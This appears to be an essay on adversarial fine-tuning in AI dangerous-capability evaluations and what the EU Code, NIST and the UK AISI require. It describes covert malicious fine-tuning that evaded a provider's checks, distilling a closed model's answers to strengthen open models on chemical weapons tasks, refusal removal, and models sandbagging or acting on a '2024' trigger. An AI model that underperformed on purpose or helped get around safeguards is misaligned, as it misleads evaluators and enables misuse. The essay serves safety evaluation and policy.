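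Adversarial fine-tuning mainly serves the first purpose. Abilities that the fine-tuning taught the model count too, because attackers can also retrain it. Redwood Research considers this kind of bound on what attackers can do fairly simple to check, at least while attack methods stay the same, because this only requires comparing the evaluators' labour and skills with the attackers'. For instance, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists they stand in for and are probably more skilled.

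Fine-tuning can also serve the second purpose, but only to stop the model from underperforming. Nobody will retrain the model in deployment, so detecting a skill that the evaluator taught it is a false alarm. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can evade safety checks by misbehaving only when "2024" appears in the prompt. Even GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could probably learn to do that if an evaluator trained it to.

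To avoid training the model on the test itself, the evaluator can use different tasks for training, but the model might underperform only on the tasks left out of training. Suppose the evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training. If the model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training doesn't include that task.

Training a model on human demonstrations can also fail to bring out its best strategies, which may differ from those of humans. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

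An evaluator could use the same fine-tuning run to assess both misuse and misalignment, but a reassuring result about attackers doesn't rule out danger from the model's own behaviour. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, a misuse test has to cover only what people can get out of a model, while a misaligned model might use abilities that no evaluator found.

### Closed models

Developers of closed models also have to consider retraining, but the attacker's budget depends on the kind of access.

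*A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who holds the weights and can choose the data, the training objective and the number of updates. Customers of a fine-tuning service control much less, because the provider can reject their data, test the trained model before handing it over and filter its answers. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) question whether such checks can stop a sophisticated attacker, because a version of GPT-4 that they trained through OpenAI's service evaded them and followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the score with the checks switched off and, separately, how much the checks lower it.

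An evaluation of the risk from stolen weights should assume an attacker with a large budget, because anyone able to steal a leading developer's weights probably also has the money and skill to fine-tune them. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can't easily learn how capable the strongest states are, because that information is secret. They also think such states may have little use for a model that can't do more than their own experts, unless it automates the work cheaply or on a large scale.

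An attacker can use a closed model's answers to train an open-weight one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this improves the open-weight model. They fine-tuned open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on eight tasks involving chemical weapons. The open-weight models had already stopped refusing requests before this training, so the gains didn't come from removing refusals.

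The researchers calculated the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

share = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (closed model's score − original score).

Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers narrowed the gap to a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 39% for Llama 3.3 70B and 25% for a model with 8 billion weights. Training on textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers helped little or made it worse. The source model's safeguards did limit the gain. In a separate comparison, training on harmless answers narrowed the gap by 34%, while training on answers about chemical weapons narrowed it by 51%.

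These percentages are uncertain. An AI judge scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. When shown two answers, it agreed with human experts about which was better 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. An older method, which counts technical keywords, gave a share of 62% for Llama 3.3 70B instead of 39%.

Training the same Llama model on answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model, closed 71% of the original gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing this risk often. An evaluation of an open-weight model can go out of date when another company releases a better closed model, and a closed model can make attackers more capable even if its own safeguards hold.

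### Cost

A seven-figure training run is too expensive for many developers and almost all outside evaluators. Even OpenAI couldn't fine-tune gpt-oss's rivals, so Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a web-browsing product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a partial substitute. Evaluators can similarly test fine-tuned versions that others have published.

Developers also don't always need the whole series of tests. If the strongest simulated attacker falls well short of the danger threshold, weaker attackers should too, provided the training worked properly. If a $36 attack already exceeds the threshold, a $5 million run won't change the decision. Testing intermediate budgets is most useful when cheap attacks stay below the threshold and expensive ones exceed it.

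The $36 attack also weakens the case for skipping adversarial fine-tuning tests entirely. An evaluator who can't afford to imitate a well-funded attacker can still imitate one with a small budget, and should report which attackers the result doesn't cover.

### The danger of creating the trained model

Adversarial fine-tuning can produce the model that the developer is worried about, which an employee could then misuse or a thief could steal. OpenAI didn't release the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of the training. They judged that the benefits of openness about the method outweighed the help it might give attackers.

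How much danger the fine-tuned copy adds depends on whether the developer will publish the original weights. If the developer is about to publish them, attackers can do their own fine-tuning, so a leak of the fine-tuned copy mostly saves them time and money. If the weights will stay private, the fine-tuned copy may be more dangerous than anything attackers could otherwise get, so the developer should guard it at least as closely as the original and delete it when the tests are over.

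The fine-tuning data can be more dangerous than the model, particularly if the developer filtered dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data. An evaluator who collects that knowledge in one dataset has done the hardest part of the attack. Fine-tuning on harmless substitutes, such as ordinary laboratory problems, reduces this danger, but the resulting score may understate what an attacker with the real material could achieve.

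For the most hazardous subjects, it may be better to accept a less complete test and allow a wider safety margin.

### Overestimates that block harmless releases

A test that uses the developer's private data and millions of dollars might make a model look dangerous even if no real attacker could get the same result. Blocking the release would then deprive researchers and companies of a useful model for little benefit. OpenAI's own standard is more moderate and calls for testing a "reasonable range" of changes that a malicious party could feasibly make.

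Evaluators also learn little about the effect of a release by assuming a very large budget, because an attacker with that budget could train some other model instead. The release may most help attackers who can afford to fine-tune a good model but not to build one, the kind Wallace and colleagues assumed.

A high score still matters even when the people of most concern are amateurs. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their training data, but a novice could use a model that an expert had trained and published.

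Testing a model against a strong attacker can also make its release easier to justify. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own training system, and the result contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The same result from a weaker test would have been less convincing. A high score from a strong attacker is a problem mainly when a developer or regulator treats it as a prediction of what ordinary attackers will do. This is less likely if the evaluator also publishes the scores for weaker attackers.

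### Better attack methods after release

Attackers can use methods invented after the test. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, and suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the evaluation as they change. A developer can also leave a safety margin between the measured score and the score it considers dangerous.

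Suppose a score of 70 is dangerous. The developer allows 4 points for abilities its test may have missed, and expects better methods to add 4 points a year at the same cost. If it keeps the model on its own servers and repeats the test every six months, it needs a margin of 4 + 2 = 6 points, so it can deploy the model if it scores 64 or less. If it publishes the weights and expects better public models to overtake the model in 18 months, it needs a margin of 4 + 6 = 10 points, so the highest acceptable score is 60.

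The yearly figure is the hardest to estimate. In the study of training on closed models' outputs, Llama closed 39% of the gap when trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 71% when trained on those of a model less than a year newer. This result covers one model in one subject, so it doesn't give a general rate, but it suggests that an allowance of a few points a year could be much too small.

Repeat tests are more useful for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a closed model's score rises too far, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, as long as nobody has stolen the weights. If an open-weight model's score rises too far after release, the developer can only warn people to prepare, so it has to leave a large enough safety margin before publishing the weights.

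## What do developers' policies and regulators require?

Developers have few binding duties to fine-tune a model before judging how dangerous it is. The EU comes closest to requiring it. US guidance recommends it, and the UK's published protocol doesn't mention it. Large developers have mostly reported removing a model's refusals without also training it for the dangerous task.

### When the EU Code calls for fine-tuning

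The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk", for example by making large cyber-attacks or biological weapons easier. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these obligations. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission describes it as voluntary. Its safety and security chapter concerns only what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

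The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, they apply to new models from 2026 and to existing ones from 2027. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

Companies that sign the Code agree to use elicitation that is at least "state of the art" and that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including when the model underperforms on purpose. The methods listed in the Code include fine-tuning the model and giving it better prompts, better tools, or more computing power per answer.

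The Code's elicitation clause lists fine-tuning only as an example, introduced by "such as". The Code's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum list, but it doesn't define "such as". A company could therefore argue that it may leave fine-tuning out.

Another clause makes that argument harder. Signatories also have to match, at the least, the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in their own risk scenarios. What this means in practice depends on the kind of access:

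- **Open weights.** The developer should fine-tune the model, even if its scenarios include only unskilled attackers, since they can use other people's fine-tuned versions.
- **A fine-tuning service.** The developer should test what customers could achieve through the service.
- **Chat access only.** Prompting may be enough, unless the scenarios include theft of the weights.

The Code requires signatories to protect unreleased weights against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If that protection works, the outsiders who can still steal the weights are probably better funded, and could also spend more on fine-tuning. But the Code doesn't specify a fine-tuning budget for evaluations, so two companies could test similar models against very different attackers and both claim to have matched the threat.

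Signatories to the European Commission's Code can't defend weak elicitation just by pointing out that their competitors do no better. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of the models it covers accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. It doesn't name any particular study, but OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is public, so a regulator could reasonably count it as part of the state of the art for open-weight models.

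### Refusals, outside evaluators and safety margins

Under the Code, evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This could be a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, "if it exists", so the developer doesn't have to create one. The developer must fund enough engineering work to find and fix refusals that make the model look less capable, so it would struggle to justify a misuse test that counts refusals as failures.

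Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer that searched early and found nobody qualified is exempt, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or on the market. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Quick benchmarks could miss a difference that appears only after fine-tuning.

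The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators may also need access to a model's internal activity and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights). The Code doesn't expressly give outside evaluators the right to fine-tune the model, but they could argue that their access is inadequate if they can't.

After release, signatories have to give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

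Each signatory to the Code defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for abilities that its tests may have missed and for improvements after the assessment, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### US and UK guidance

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers maximise a model's evaluation score by adjusting prompts and software, fine-tuning the model, or using other means. If attackers could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers should allow for the difference when they interpret the results.

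NIST recommends comparing the skill, time and resources of safeguard testers with those of a relevant attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or by splitting a hard task into easier parts. NIST also suggests testing the model with and without safeguards and finding the lowest level of access at which an attack succeeds. This resembles a backwards evaluation, although NIST doesn't tell testers to start with the strongest attacker.

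A NIST appendix on chemical and biological risks describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, a trained scientist, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each attacker's scientific skill, time, materials and ability to use AI models, which may include fine-tuning them on private data. NIST doesn't quantify any of these factors.

This guidance has little force. NIST calls it voluntary, and the January 2025 text is a second draft. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the responses as still being processed. NIST's newer draft, from January 2026, covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every evaluation objective. The agency expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other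 kinds of evaluation later.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute does its own testing. It doesn't bind developers. The techniques it lists are better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and software that lets one or more copies of a model work through a problem. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

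Fine-tuning isn't on the list, although the institute's researchers used it in the auditing game with locked models. Outside testers often can't train the models they evaluate because they access them through the developer's servers. The institute does consider how attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous subject and computing power.

Fine-tuning is also missing from the July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guide doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, but it recommends that evaluators who try to get around safeguards describe their methods.

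| Guidance | Model without refusals | Training for the dangerous task | Attacker budget | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code, July 2025 | Access for evaluators, if such a model exists | An example of good elicitation; in effect needed if the relevant attackers can do it | Match the relevant attackers; no figure | Required, with exceptions |
| NIST, second draft, January 2025 | Consider testing without safeguards | Recommended as one way to maximise the score | Allow for any gap; no figure | Consider the testers' independence |
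| AI Security Institute, undated | Not discussed | Not listed | Consider attackers' skills and computing; no figure | The institute is itself an outside tester |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 | Record whether safeguards were on | Not listed | None | Written for outside testers |

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Even if a developer runs a thorough test, outsiders need to know which version of the model it tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers report results for both a "pre-mitigation" model that doesn't refuse anything and the model with its safeguards in place. If no version without refusals exists, they say the developer should make one for the test.

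Either result can mislead without the other. A model that always refuses may look safe, but an attacker might steal its weights or find a new jailbreak. A model that complies with every dangerous request may still be harmless if it can't do what people ask. Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination would mean:

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but future models need better safeguards |
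| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe on the developer's servers, but not with open weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

They want developers to give both results to approved government bodies, use standard methods, and publish at least whether the model crossed each danger threshold. Governments could then see how much a release depends on its safeguards.

The top row underestimates the risk from open weights, because removing a model's refusals doesn't show what it could do after training for the dangerous task. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 55, and a model scores 30 as released, 50 without refusals and 58 after training for the task. A developer that reported only the first two scores would place the model below the threshold, even though an attacker could download it and train it to exceed the threshold. Bowen and colleagues accept that a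 test can give only a lower bound on the risk. For open-weight models, developers should therefore report a third result, measured after training the model to increase the dangerous capability.

The EU Code moved in this direction during drafting. Bowen and colleagues quote the second draft, which would have had developers compare the risk with and without safeguards. In the final version, the European Commission asks developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". The final wording is stronger if full elicitation includes fine-tuning, because it covers abilities that removing the safeguards wouldn't bring out.

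The public may not see this comparison. Signatories send their full reports, including how they elicited the model's capabilities, to the EU's AI Office. They must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details from it.

### What the large developers have reported

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. They praised OpenAI for comparing versions of its o1 model with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but hadn't reported how often these still refused or what the results were with the safeguards on.

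Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, even though customers could fine-tune the model on Google's cloud service without restrictions on their training data. Some customers could therefore have elicited more dangerous capabilities from the model than Google's evaluators did. Meta published a single sentence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from Llama 3.1. In its cybersecurity tests, some of the models it described as "without guardrails" still refused requests.

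The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares later models with the EU Code's elicitation provisions. The table combines the two reviews.

| Developer | Model without refusals, early 2025 | Model without refusals, November 2025 | Training for the dangerous task, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1: yes, with results for both versions | GPT-5: yes, but unclear for which tests | None clearly reported for GPT-5 |
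| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5: "low-refusal" version | Claude Sonnet 4.5: yes, in CBRN tests | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5: no | Gemini 2.5 Pro: none listed | None listed |
| Meta | Llama 3.1: unclear | Llama 4: no elicitation listed | None listed |

The Future of Life Institute lists many other elicitation methods for the first three companies. Google DeepMind, for example, gave Gemini tools and 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. For OpenAI, the institute lists "custom post-training", with helpful-only versions as an example. This phrase leaves it unclear whether OpenAI only removed GPT-5's refusals or also trained it in a dangerous subject.

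OpenAI clearly did both with gpt-oss, and also stated an attacker budget and sought outside review. Anthropic also went beyond removing refusals when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on an older Claude's answers.

Neither review lists an attacker budget for the other three companies. Outside groups often tested models from some of them, but usually with safeguards in place. METR, for instance, tested several OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Bowen and colleagues suspect that outside testers often couldn't get a version without safeguards.

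The 2026 reports on the open-weight models Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3 mention no adversarial fine-tuning, so published tests give little sign of a change. The developers may have run such tests and kept the results private. The reports also don't show what each company's current safety policy requires. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them, so running a test on one model doesn't commit a company to repeating it on the next.

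### How these rules compare with chip certification

Under the European Commission's Code, the AI developer chooses its outside evaluators. They must be financially independent and have expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and good information security. No accreditation body checks this, whereas a Common Criteria certificate requires tests by an accredited laboratory. The Code counts a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as a sign of sufficient expertise for members of an evaluation team, but neither shows that someone can run a competent fine-tuning attack.

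Chip laboratories also rate attacks on a common points scale. AI developers don't have one, so even two honest companies can mean different things by a "realistic" attacker. NIST's three profiles and the Code's thief with €1 million could be a starting point for a shared scale, but it would also need to cover training data, fine-tuning skill and computing power.

The pass criteria for some chip tests are public. The leakage test under FIPS 140-3, for example, specifies how many traces to record. Signatories of the EU Code set their own risk levels, which must be measurable, but they don't have to publish all the details. OpenAI didn't share its thresholds for High capability in biology even with METR.

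Certifying AI models the way chips are certified wouldn't solve all of this. Accredited laboratories missed the EUCLEAK flaw in chips for years, and a laboratory that didn't fine-tune a model could similarly certify it without learning what an attacker could do with it.

### The case for flexible wording

A detailed fine-tuning rule could soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. If regulators required a fixed number of training examples, developers might meet the number with poor examples, or keep using a method after researchers had found a better one. A duty to use the state of the art requires developers to update their methods as better ones become available.

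Chip testing has already had this trouble with the number of traces in the 2016 leakage-testing standard.

Industry groups have also asked for flexibility. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, urged NIST to tailor its guidance to different models, consider whether companies could feasibly comply, and state where the science of measurement is still lacking. A strict rule would also require every developer to pay for fine-tuning and accept the danger of keeping the resulting model.

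But flexible wording lets the company that wants to release the model choose the test. The company has a reason to prefer a weaker test, because a more demanding one costs more and the company may have to delay the release if the score is too high.

Regulators could let developers choose their method but set strict rules for what they disclose. Similarly, NIST already suggests that a developer using a different practice can document it and explain why it works at least as well. For fine-tuning, a developer would state which attacker it assumed, whether it removed refusals, whether it trained the model for the dangerous task, and how much each step raised the score. A developer that didn't fine-tune would have to say so and explain why the attackers it is worried about couldn't fine-tune the model.
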